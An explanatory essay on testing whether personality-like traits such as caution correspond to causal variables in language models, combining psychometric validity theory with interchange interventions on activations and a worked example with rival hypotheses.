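# Testing a hypothesized trait variable with interchange interventions on activations

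## What it means for a trait to be a cause inside a network

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. People who build, use and study these models often describe them with words for human personality, such as "cautious" or "sycophantic" (tending to tell users what they would like to hear). Researchers have also given language models psychologists' questionnaires and reported the scores as personality profiles. A trait word may only summarize a model's behavior, or it may refer to something in the network that produces the behavior. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, try to determine which is true by experiment. In one such experiment, they copy internal values from one run of a network into another and check what happens to the output.

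Suppose a model strongly agrees on a questionnaire that it checks things twice. It also asks before it deletes a file, adds a warning to medical advice and declines to guess when a user wants a firm number. The network may compute a single quantity, a degree of caution, that all these behaviors depend on. Or training may have instilled the habits separately, the warnings from one kind of text and the care with files from another, and "cautious" is just a human observer's word for the collection. If the behaviors depend on one quantity, changing it should affect all of them at once, including some that nobody has examined yet. If the habits are separate, good conduct with files is poor evidence about medical advice. A *trait variable* is a single quantity that stands for a trait and influences behavior in many situations.

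### A causal definition of validity

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem with people. They call it validity, the question of whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid for temperature because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury climb.

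Borsboom and colleagues contrast this with a tradition concerned mainly with how test scores correlate with other scores and what they mean within a theory. They conclude that people who want to validate a test should study the processes by which the attribute affects the answers. Nobody can follow those processes in much detail in a human brain, but in a network they consist of arithmetic, and a researcher with access to the model can read and overwrite any intermediate number.

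The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet for some traits than for others. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which also applies the causal theory to language models, uses anxiety as its example. A model might agree that it worries about the future, but anxiety in humans presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established any of these for current models. A trait variable requires less. For caution, it need only be a quantity that affects many behaviors in the way the word "caution" would lead one to expect, whether or not the model feels anything.

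### What correlations between answers leave open

The usual evidence for a trait is that answers to different questions are correlated. People who agree that they worry a lot also tend to agree that they get upset easily. Psychologists measure this with statistics such as Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between a test's items. *MindShift* (2025) gave language models a clinical questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and reported robust alpha values as part of its case that the questionnaire is a valid tool for assessing the models' personality traits. High correlations are what one would expect if a single trait lay behind the answers, but one would also expect them under several other explanations.

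Causal models make the difficulty precise. A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of its direct causes. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule and leaving the other rules unchanged. For example, air pressure determines both the reading on a barometer and the weather, so the reading and the weather correlate strongly. Intervening on the air pressure would change both, but intervening on the reading, by turning the needle by hand, would not change the weather.

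Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, apply this reasoning to psychological tests. Their simplest case has three variables. In one model, A causes B and B causes C. In a second model, B causes both A and C. Any table of correlations supports the two models equally, but an intervention can distinguish them, because changing B from outside changes A only in the second model. Test items can present the same ambiguity. If one hidden variable drives every item (the common-cause model of a trait), the items will correlate. But four items that all influence one another, without a hidden variable, may produce correlations that fit the common-cause model just as well. An intervention would help here too, because changing one item would change the others if the items influence one another, but not if they only share a cause.

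This alternative is realistic for language models. When an experimenter leaves earlier questions and answers in the conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the input for its second. A run of cautious answers may then come from the model's tendency to continue a text the way it began.

A good statistical fit does not guarantee that a hidden variable exists. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) cites a 1978 demonstration by Wood in which people tossed coins and the tosses were scored as answers to test items. The results fit the Rasch model perfectly, although this standard model assumes that one hidden ability lies behind all the answers. The paper adds that the covariances used in factor analysis would not distinguish the five factors of human personality from a typology with six kinds of people.

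With language models there is also direct evidence of a rival cause. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, wrote down a simple account of how a respondent answers an item on a rating scale with midpoint m:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here θ is the respondent's trait and b is a response bias, a tendency to pick high or low numbers whatever the item is about. The constant k is +1 for a forward item ("I worry about things") and −1 for a reverse item ("I keep my cool"). On a five-point scale with midpoint 3, a respondent with a high trait (θ = 4) and no bias averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items. A respondent with a middling trait (θ = 3) and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. If the questionnaire had only forward items, the two respondents would be indistinguishable, and both would look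 consistent.

The equation also gives a way to test whether respondents differ mostly in the trait or in bias. A respondent's average forward answer is θ + b and average reverse answer is 2m − θ + b, so across respondents the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation is therefore negative when respondents differ mostly in the trait and positive when they differ mostly in bias. Meyer and colleagues applied this test to answers from 20,993 people and 56 language models on a 300-item personality inventory, giving the models each item in a fresh conversation. For the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Five of the models returned the same number for every item. Bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of the variation between people.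 It was weaker in more capable models but still present.

So consistent answers from a language model may well have a common cause, and that cause may be a tendency to choose one end of the scale. This undermines questionnaire profiles more than it undermines the idea of a trait variable, because Meyer and colleagues measured how models differ on questionnaires, and a network could still compute a degree of caution that governs what it does with files.

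*MindShift* also offers evidence that comes closer to an experiment. It wrote psychological biases into the prompts and took score shifts in the expected direction as a sign of validity. But a prompt can affect the answers by more than one route. Van Bork and colleagues note that, in people, heavy drinking might lower an IQ score by lowering intelligence or by interfering with the answers directly, and it is hard to find out which because intelligence shows itself only in the answers. Likewise, an instruction to act anxious might set an internal quantity on which all the answers depend, or the network might compare each item with the instruction separately, with no such quantity in between.

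### Differences between systems and causes within one

Personality psychologists mostly study differences between people, and Meyer and colleagues likewise studied differences between models. Psychometricians and philosophers have disputed whether a variable found through such comparisons must also be a cause inside each individual. Their dispute bears on what an experiment on a single network can investigate.

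Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that a trait on which people differ need not be a cause inside any one of them. They consider the claim that a less intelligent Einstein would have done worse on an IQ test. They read it as a comparison between people, meaning that a less intelligent person in Einstein's place would have scored lower, rather than as a description of a cause in Einstein's head. They go through the steps by which Einstein might complete a number series, from perceiving the item to holding it in working memory, recalling addition and finding the rule, and they find no step at which general intelligence enters. By contrast, they think height can be a cause within one person, because platform shoes move Einstein along the same dimension on which he differs from taller people, with the same effect on which library shelves he can reach.

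Borsboom and colleagues also cite simulations by Molenaar and colleagues in which each simulated person had a different internal structure, such as one hidden factor for one person and two for another. A model with only one or two hidden variables still fitted the group excellently when everyone was compared at a single moment. The structure of the differences in a group can therefore be a poor guide to the structure of its members. Borsboom and colleagues were still willing to say that differences in the hidden variable cause differences in scores between groups of people, but they refused to extend that claim to individuals.

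The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a trait cannot be a cause only at the population level. As Borsboom reports it, the argument uses Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which treats causal claims as claims about interventions and writes the intervention that sets X to the value x as do(X = x). On this theory, a variable that is a cause in a population must also be a cause in some part of that population, and Weinberger concludes that it must be a cause in at least one person. Anyone who believes that variation in the g-factor, the general factor of intelligence, causes variation in IQ scores would then also have to accept that for some person, say John, an intervention that changed his intelligence would change his scores as the g-factor model predicts.

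Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences*, replied that John's position on the g-factor is a fact about John and everybody else. Psychometricians typically scale the factor so that the population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. "John's g-factor score is 1" then means only that 84% of the population score below John. One could carry out do(g = 0) for John by lowering his intelligence, or by leaving him alone and changing the population until its mean rises from 0 to 1 with the same spread, which makes his new score (1 − 1)/1 = 0. Both are legitimate interventions on the variable, because it records only John's place in the ranking. Smoking is different because John would either smoke or not even if he were the last person on Earth, so any intervention on his smoking has to change John. Borsboom's other example is the 2014 Tour de France. Vincenzo Nibali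 would not have received the yellow jersey if he had finished second, but he could have finished second without riding any slower if someone else had ridden faster.

This seems a sound reply to Weinberger, though it establishes less than it may appear to. Borsboom shows that a purely comparative reading of the causal claim is consistent, but in the same paper calls that reading unsatisfying, because under it a search for genes for intelligence or for the neural basis of personality makes hardly any sense. People who search for such things assume that there is something to find in the individual. People who say that a network is cautious, and expect this to explain what it does, likewise assume that there is something to find in the network.

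Researchers can make either kind of claim about language models, and each kind needs its own evidence. "Model A is more cautious than model B" places A in a ranking, and A can fall in that ranking without changing if other developers release more cautious models. "Model A computes a degree of caution, and its behavior depends on the result" would be true or false even if A were the only model. Swapping activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, alters one network during one run, so the experiment tests only the second, within-system claim. Caution could be a good dimension for ranking models even if none of them contained a trait variable for it.

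According to the 2003 paper, a person's position on the hidden variable is also a constant in a standard measurement model, and a constant cannot be a cause because an effect cannot vary with something that never varies. Likewise, if a network had the same degree of caution on every input, a swap between two of its runs would replace the value with an identical one. The trait therefore has to vary between runs before anyone can test it this way. For instance, the instructions at the start of the conversation could call for a careful assistant in one run and a bold one in the other.

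### Interventions that psychologists cannot make

Language models allow experiments that Borsboom and colleagues could only wish for, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) builds part of its argument on this. The position paper, which first appeared in July 2025, adopts the causal theory of validity and holds that human tests do not meet it by default when given to a language model. It compares the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. A personality test is calibrated on a particular human population, and its scores keep their meaning elsewhere only if the items relate to the trait in the same way there.

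Sühr and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness (the strength of the statistical link between the item and the trait) is 0.60. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, here 36%. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explains about 6%. The loading might be low because runs of the same model with the same prompt hardly differ in any trait, and the researchers did have to drop 18 items because the answers never varied. However, they report that earlier attempts to create variation, for example by assigning the model personas, did not reproduce the human pattern either. The result is evidence against scoring GPT-4 with this human questionnaire, but GPT-4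 could still have some trait of its own that the questionnaire misses.

Sühr and colleagues take working memory as their precedent for establishing that an attribute exists. Psychologists hypothesized in the 1970s that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and took decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but distinct. Machine learning researchers have an advantage over psychologists in testing the causal condition, because they can modify a model's parameters, data or context and check whether the measurements change as a theory of the trait predicts. They can also run each trial without the model remembering the last one. Activations should be added to this list of things to modify. A change of context, like alcohol in the earlier example, can affect the answers by many routes. A change to the activations starts at a place the researcher chooses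 inside the network, though that place may hold other things besides the trait.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) doubts that the causal theory suits language models at all. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, over and above behaving in the corresponding ways. Equating the attribute with the behavior does not rescue the theory, because one behavior generally does not cause another. Freiesleben prefers to define such constructs by their place in a network of relations to other constructs, an approach that goes back to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. Interpretability researchers might find the attribute inside the model, but Freiesleben judges their results so far too narrow, because they concern things like Paris, the Golden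 Gate Bridge or addition. Freiesleben would be persuaded by a robust mapping between internal structures and the behavior that goes with a complex capability. This fairly describes what is missing, but it is also a reason to run the experiments, since the causal theory treats the existence of an attribute as something to be discovered.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer updates the list at every position in the text, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. The list at one position after one layer is an *activation vector*, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every possible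 next token. The activations change with every input, even though the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same.

A quantity of interest may be spread over many entries of this vector, so researchers look for *directions*. A direction is a vector u of length 1. The amount of an activation vector h that lies along u is the dot product u·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, if h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. If a network did compute a degree of caution, the value might be the amount along some direction at a certain layer and position. This isn't guaranteed, but researchers adopt it as a working assumption because directions are easy to find and manipulate.

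Probing and steering are two common ways to look for traits in activations, but neither establishes that the trait causes the model's ordinary behavior. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "careful" or "bold" instructions, from the activation vector. Its success shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. The word "careful" in the instructions can leave a trace at later positions while the answer depends on something else. In *steering*, researchers add a fixed vector v, at some strength α, to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, and check whether the model becomes more careful. If it does, they have shown that they can change the behavior by intervening there. But suppose the amount along v ranges between −2 and 2 on ordinary inputs and the researchers add 10. The network is then in a state it never reaches by itself, and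 the intervention may work by a route that plays no part in its ordinary caution, for example by making warning words more likely whatever the request. In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run a base input and replace part of its activations with the values that the same part had in the run of a source input. A successful swap is evidence that naturally occurring values play the role that the trait hypothesis assigns to them. The combination of two runs can still be one the network would never produce, so the method reduces the problem of artificial states but does not remove it. It also needs a more precise prediction than "more careful". Researchers have to state in advance which output each pair of inputs should give, and for that they need a small causal model with the trait as one of its variables.

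## Writing the trait hypothesis as a causal model

In interpretability research, a *high-level model* is a small causal model of what a network computes. For a trait, it must specify which inputs set the trait, the values the trait can take, the situations the network will face, the behaviors possible in those situations, and the behavior that follows from each combination of trait value and situation. Psychologists have used similar models since Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in 1904, and their disputes show what besides a trait could produce the same behavior.

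### One hidden cause or many linked habits

Van Bork and colleagues express the *common-cause model*, in which one hidden variable drives every test item, as an equation for the answer to item i:

X_i = λ_i η + e_i

Here η is the latent (hidden) variable, such as extraversion. The loading λ_i is the strength of its effect on item i, and e_i contains everything that affects that item alone. The covariance of two items is then λ_i λ_j times the variance of η. If that variance is 1, two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 have a covariance of 0.48. Because η is the only cause the items share, they do not correlate among people with the same value of η. Psychometricians call this *local independence*.

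Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, reject the hidden cause. They describe personality as a system of connected components, such as liking people and liking parties, that influence one another directly. Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, give this idea a mathematical form that they take from the physics of magnets, the Ising model. Each item x_i is either +1 or −1, and the probability of a whole pattern of answers x is

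Pr(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σ τ_i x_i + Σ ω_ij x_i x_j)

The number τ_i is item i's own tendency toward +1, ω_ij is the strength of the link between items i and j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The worked example has three items, all with τ = −0.1, and links of strength 0.5 join item 1 to item 2 and item 2 to item 3. If the items are three careful habits and +1 means that a habit is present, all three are absent with probability 0.351 and present with probability 0.193, so all three agree 54% of the time. Without the links, three habits that were each just as common would all agree only about 27% of the time. An observer would often see a consistently careful or consistently careless character, although no variable in the system represents carefulness.

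Enough data would expose this chain. Habits 1 and 3 are independent among cases with the same value of habit 2, which would not happen if a hidden cause drove all three. But data cannot always distinguish direct effects from a hidden cause. Epskamp and colleagues show that Ising models yield exactly the same probabilities as a certain class of latent-variable models. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) describes three mathematically equivalent models, each with its own explanation of the correlations. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) calls these explanations common cause, reciprocal effect and common effect. In a common-effect model, the items make up the variable. Van Bork and colleagues give the example of healthy eating, which consists of things like eating vegetables and avoiding sugar and probably causes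 neither. "Cautious" might be a word of this kind. Explanations can also be combined. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, 2016) describes models in which items share a latent variable and also influence one another directly.

Epskamp and colleagues wrote that identifying the latent variable independently would refute the network model, for instance by showing that the variable behind depression items is a shortage of serotonin in the brain. They thought this unlikely and advised psychometricians to favor network models. Wilt (2012) agreed with Cramer and colleagues that a factor from a statistical analysis is not itself a cause, but objected that they had ignored theories about the neurophysiological causes of personality. In a language model, researchers can try to identify the latent variable independently by searching the activations.

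Researchers can also rule out one version of the network model by asking each question in a fresh conversation, so that no answer can influence another. Training may still have linked the behaviors, since an update that makes a model more careful with files can also change its medical advice. After training, though, such a link would have to be either a quantity that both behaviors depend on or two separate habits that training happened to change together.

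The trait hypothesis for a language model also specifies what sets the latent variable, which Van Bork's equation leaves out. Many cues act through one trait variable, and that variable affects many behaviors. For example, a plain instruction to be careful, a job description and a story about an earlier mistake may all raise caution. Local independence then has a counterpart on the input side. Once the trait value and the situation are fixed, behavior doesn't depend on which cue set the trait. If two cues produce the same degree of caution, they must have the same effect on file deletion, medical advice and every other behavior in the causal model.

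Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, provide a rough check on this idea. They raised 24 traits, one at a time, in three language models, using an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, further training on 50 example answers, or reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for showing the trait. After each attempt, they measured how the other traits had shifted. If every method did nothing except raise one variable, the side effects should follow the same pattern under every method. The rank correlation between the side effects of instructions and those of training on example answers was 0.58, and between those of reinforcement learning and training on example answers it was 0.42. The correlation was higher, at 0.71, between the side effects in different models trained on the same examples.

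The methods may all set one shared quantity, but they evidently have other effects too. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that their example answers never conveyed a single trait cleanly, and they ran each combination only once. Because the cues as a whole have different effects, a test of a trait variable has to isolate the part of the activations that the cues have in common.

### The caution example

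In a small invented test, each prompt describes an assistant as cautious or bold, presents one of four situations with two options labeled A and B, and asks which option the assistant chooses.

| Situation | Cautious option | Bold option |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants an old folder cleared out | List the files and ask first | Delete the folder at once |
| A user wants to pay a new supplier | Confirm the account number first | Send the money at once |
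| A user asks whether two medicines are safe together | Suggest asking a pharmacist | Say that they are safe |
| A user wants a forecast of next year's sales | Give a wide range | Give one firm figure |

The high-level model has three input variables. The description sets the trait T, which is 1 for cautious and 0 for bold. The situation S is one of the four rows. The layout L is 1 if the letter A marks the cautious option and 0 if B marks it. The rule for the answer Y is

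Y = A if T = L, and Y = B otherwise.

For example, a bold assistant (T = 0) that sees the cautious option under A (L = 1) should answer B. The rule for the letter doesn't include the situation, because every situation has one cautious and one bold option. The situation determines which action the letter stands for, such as deleting a folder or naming a sales figure. Two trait values, two layouts and four situations give 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 inputs.

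A trait with only two values is crude, but it gives an exact prediction for every input. A graded version could let T run from 0 to 1 and give each situation its own threshold, so that a moderately cautious assistant would confirm the account number but still name one sales figure. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly represents a model's degree of belief in a statement as a latent number between 0 and 1. It considers common-sense constraints on how behavior depends on that number, for instance that the probabilities a model states should tend to rise with it. Such constraints matter because a rule that can take any shape will fit almost any behavior. Researchers testing graded caution should therefore fix the thresholds before looking at the results of any swap.

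The layout has to vary because the trait and the answer letter would otherwise be impossible to tell apart. If A always marked the cautious option, every cautious run would end in A and every bold run in B. The network has to compute the letter somewhere before its output. If researchers copied that stored letter from a cautious run into a bold one, the answer would change from B to A, as the trait model predicts, even if the network had no trait variable.

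The two explanations predict different answers whenever the base and source inputs have different layouts, and the same answer when the layouts match. In one pair with different layouts, the base input has a bold assistant and the cautious option under A, so the answer is B. The source input has a cautious assistant and the cautious option under B, so the answer is also B. If the swap copies the trait, the base run now has a cautious assistant with the cautious option under A, and the answer should change to A. If the swap copies a stored answer letter, the answer should remain B.

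Researchers also need to confirm that the unmodified network gives the 16 predicted answers, because attempts to induce a trait do not always work. Hunter and colleagues found that eight examples of risk-taking in the prompt did not make Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, noticeably more inclined to take risks. If a bold description likewise failed to change the answer about medicines, the high-level model would be wrong about those inputs even without an intervention.

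One can also define traits without a variable like T. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) define them by behavioral tendencies, which they explicitly contrast with a model's internal states. Their trait measure is a function that scores a list of inputs and responses, and a trait is a particular score. A model has the trait consistently to the extent that its scores over repeated samples stay close to that value, measured by mean squared deviation. In one experiment, they repeatedly drew 100 yes-or-no questions and calculated the percentage of answers that expressed hostility to LGBTQ people. GPT-4 had the lowest scores and the smallest spread.

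In the caution example, such a measure could be the share of cautious answers. A network with one trait variable and a network with four unrelated habits could both score 100% with the cautious description and 0% with the bold one. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the two networks would have the same trait. This suits their aim of describing behavior without taking a view on what goes on inside the network. But the definition implies nothing about the effect of changing the activations, so an interchange intervention can neither support nor refute it.

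### Rival models of the same answers

Besides the stored-letter model, at least four other high-level models give the same 16 answers as the trait model. Distinguishing each one from the trait model requires its own set of inputs.

The simplest alternative is a copy of the persona word. The network might carry a trace of "cautious" or "bold" forward from the description and look up the matching option when it reaches the question. The 16 inputs can't rule this out if the same two words always set the trait. Researchers can add descriptions that use neither word, such as "You once lost a client's data by acting too fast, and you have never forgotten it." They can also put both words into every prompt, as in "Your predecessor was bold, but you are cautious" and "Your predecessor was cautious, but you are bold." A trait variable should take the same value for the story about the lost data as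 for the word "cautious", even though the story gives the network no such word to copy, and swaps between story prompts and prompts that use the word should work in both directions.

Alternatively, the description might set a separate habit for each situation: folders, payments, medicines and forecasts. Pairs in which the source and base have different situations can distinguish this from a general degree of caution. Suppose the source has a cautious assistant and the folder, and the base has a bold assistant and the forecast. After the swap, the assistant should give a wide range if general caution was copied, but the forecast should stay bold if only a habit about folders was copied.

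The position of the swap affects this comparison. Language models process text from left to right, so if the description comes first, the activations there are the same whatever situation follows. If the network had encoded the four habits separately at that point, a swap would copy all four and look like a swap of one trait. Researchers can avoid this by swapping at a position after the situation, or by adding a description with mixed habits, such as an assistant who is careful with files but daring with forecasts. The two-valued trait model cannot represent that assistant. If the network follows the description, it can keep those habits separate, at least when a prompt requires it.

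The model could also have several narrower traits, rather than one trait or four separate habits. Two of the situations involve actions that are hard to undo, and two involve claims that go beyond the evidence. Reluctance to act and reluctance to assert could be separate variables that the word "cautious" happens to raise together. Hunter and colleagues treat similar tendencies as separate traits, with one test for willingness to take risks and another for how confidently a model states its views. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) similarly proposes that sycophancy is a mixture of more basic traits, and derives directions in activation space for sycophancy and for the six traits of the HEXACO personality model.

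Pairs from the caution example can also test for narrower traits. If caution consists of two traits, a swap from the folder to the payment should work, but a swap from the folder to the forecast should fail. Adding descriptions that separate the two traits also helps, such as an assistant who acts quickly but never claims more than it knows. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* makes a comparable statistical check by testing whether two latent numbers fit behavior better than one. Human questionnaires are less helpful for deciding how many variables to allow, since *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found that the latent structure of language models' answers was largely arbitrary and very different from that of people's answers.

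The broadest alternative hypothesis is that the network computes something like "behave well" or "behave badly", and caution follows as one instance of good behavior. This is possible because the cautious option in all four situations is also the one a company would probably want its assistant to choose.

Several findings make this rival plausible. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) recorded the activations of three models while the models displayed each of 240 traits. The main dimension on which the traits differed ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. In Hunter and colleagues' statistical analysis of behavior, willingness to take risks loaded at 0.83 on the same factor as narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. Training models to take more risks also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

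*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models on 45 questionnaires about many psychological traits. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Models at one end were more likely to attribute inner experiences to themselves and less likely to agree with socially desirable statements. This result shows how easily one broad tendency can be mistaken for many specific traits. However, it describes differences between models, so it does not show that any one model computes a general evaluation.

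To separate caution from good behavior, researchers need situations in which caution is the worse choice. Suppose a soccer team needs a goal in the last minute and must either keep its defenders back or send everyone forward. A cautious character might still keep them back. A swap from a cautious source should therefore move the answer toward defending if it copies caution, and toward attacking if it copies a tendency to choose well. Researchers can also use sources that are equally careful but differ in another virtue, such as a kind assistant and a cruel one. The difference between these sources would affect the answers about the folder and the payment if the swapped variable were a general evaluation, but not if it were a trait variable for caution.

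The 16 inputs are therefore enough to test for a stored letter, and for separate habits or narrower traits if the swap comes after the situation. Testing for the copied word and the general evaluation requires more inputs, however well the trait model does on the original set.

### Induced personas and the default character

In the caution example, T varies with the persona descriptions in the prompt. This is convenient, but it affects what a successful test would mean. People who call a language model cautious usually mean its *default disposition*, the way it behaves when nobody has told it what to be like. A persona description produces an *induced persona*, and a model might compute a degree of caution only for characters it has been asked to play.

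Much research on personas uses characters described in a prompt. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression* (2026) changes stored activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to move it from one character, a terse emergency-room nurse, to another, an anxious graduate of a coding bootcamp. Both characters come from system prompts, the instructions at the start of a conversation. Such an experiment can show how the network represents a character that someone has described to it, but it leaves open whether the network's own usual manner depends on the same activations.

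A network might use the same quantity for characters other than the assistant. To answer "Maria is cautious. Which option would Maria choose?", it has to compute what a cautious person would do, and it might use the same computation when the description applies to itself. Researchers could add questions about Maria and check whether swapping activations between those prompts and prompts about the assistant succeeds. If it does, the variable stands for the caution of whichever character is under discussion. The variable would still cause behavior in role-play, but it would be weaker evidence about the model's own disposition.

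Prompts without a description partly get around the problem. Even if the default character's caution never varies, a default run can serve as the source for a bold run. Suppose the model picks the cautious option in all four situations when the prompt has no description. The trait model then assigns the default T = 1, and copying that value into a bold run should make the answer cautious. If it does, the default value has the same effect as an induced one, which suggests that ordinary behavior and role-play rely on the same variable.

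This comparison has its own confounder, because a bold persona may also be further from the default assistant overall. Lu and colleagues gave their three models 275 roles and looked for the main dimensions on which the resulting activations differed. On the largest dimension, the default assistant was almost at one extreme, 3% of the range from the end. On the next nine it was well inside the range. A swap from the default into a bold run might therefore restore the whole assistant persona, including its caution, rather than caution alone. Suitable controls would be cautious characters unlike the assistant, such as a suspicious hermit, and bold characters similar to it, such as a decisive consultant.

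Long conversations can also vary the trait without anyone having to name it. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other practical tasks kept models close to their default character, while emotionally vulnerable users and requests to reflect on the model's own nature drew them away from it. If a model became less cautious over such a conversation, researchers could use an early and a late turn as source and base. This change would be closer to a natural shift in disposition than one produced by describing a persona. But the two turns would also differ in topic, length and emotional tone, and a swap could copy any of these differences.

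Drift may also occur because the model imitates its earlier behavior. Ward and colleagues call a trait *stationary* if its distribution of scores does not depend on earlier turns in the conversation, and *reflective* if the expected score matches the model's earlier behavior. They placed prepared answers of varying quality at the start of a conversation and measured what followed. GPT-4's harmfulness was approximately stationary, but its truthfulness became reflective after many untruthful answers. A quantity such as "continue as before" could make a trait reflective. Researchers could distinguish this quantity from caution by using a conversation in which the model has been careless about something unrelated to risk, such as spelling.

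Finally, researchers can fine-tune a copy of the model, by training it further on a small set of examples, until it is bold without being told to be. They can then run the copy and the original on the same prompt and swap activations between them. The prompt contains no persona word or description to act out, so this comes closest to a difference in default disposition. However, it compares two networks, and a difference between systems can even go in the opposite direction from the changes within one. Godman and Bellander give an example in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*. People who write faster are generally also more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when writing faster. Likewise, the difference between a bold copy and a cautious original might not match the change within the original when its caution varies.

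Fine-tuning also changes activations in ways that have little to do with the intended trait. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each toward a different trait, and measured how the average activations on 50 neutral prompts shifted. All 24 shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, even for traits that should have been opposites, and a component common to all of them made up about half the length of each shift. Swapping in activations from a bold copy would also transfer this component. Hunter and colleagues also trained models on examples that targeted no trait in particular, and many traits shifted anyway. Such a copy would be a useful control for the caution test, because swaps from it would show how much of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general. A cautious copy made with the same procedure as the bold one would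 be a better control, since the two would share most of the unwanted change and differ mainly in the trait.

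## Swapping activations between two runs

An interchange intervention uses two runs of the same network to test one variable of a high-level model. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to this partial sum. The network outputs 9 on the base input (1, 3, 5) and 15 on the source input (4, 5, 6).

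Researchers run the source and record the activations at the place where they think the network keeps the partial sum. They then run the base, overwrite the activations there with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network compute an output. Finally, they make the same swap in the high-level model. The source's partial sum is 4 + 5 = 9 and the base's third number is still 5, so the prediction is 14. If the network outputs 14, that is some evidence that the place holds the partial sum. If it outputs 9, the swap changed nothing that matters to the answer, and if it outputs 15, the swap probably copied more than the partial sum.

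### The formal condition

Let Z be the activations that an alignment pairs with the trait variable T, and let Z(s) and T(s) be the values of Z and T on the source input s. With b as the base input, the swap in the network N and the matching swap in the high-level model H are

N(b; do(Z = Z(s))) and H(b; do(T = T(s)))

In the first expression, the network runs on the base while Z stays fixed at the values it has when the network processes the source. In the second, the high-level model runs on the base with the source's trait value. The trait hypothesis passes on this pair if both give the same answer.

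Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the general relation that such swaps test. H is a *constructive causal abstraction* of N under an alignment if, for every input x and every intervention I = i on the network,

τ(N(x; do(I = i))) = H(τ(x); do(τ(I = i)))

The function τ translates the network's values into those of the high-level model. In the caution example, it turns a prompt into a description, a situation and a layout, and it turns the output probabilities into whichever of A and B is more probable. The equation means that intervening on the network and then translating the output gives the same result as translating the input and the intervention first and then running the high-level model.

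Prompts and answers are easy to translate, but nobody knows in advance which activation values mean "cautious". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines whatever values Z takes on an input with T = 1 as meaning T = 1. Values that no input produces have no translation, so the condition covers only interventions that use values from real runs. If a cautious prompt and a bold prompt produced exactly the same values of Z, the definition would contradict itself, and the abstraction would fail under that alignment.

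The 16 inputs of the caution example form 256 ordered pairs, including 16 that pair an input with itself, where the swap changes nothing. Researchers could run all 256, but they could never run every pair of prompts that a model might receive in ordinary use. *PLOT* (2026) therefore warns that high accuracy on the tested pairs does not by itself establish a constructive abstraction.

### One swap in the caution example

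One earlier pair had a bold base with the cautious option under A and a cautious source with the cautious option under B. If the base is about the folder and the source is about the new supplier, both assistants answer B. The bold assistant is choosing to delete the folder at once, and the cautious one is choosing to confirm the account number first.

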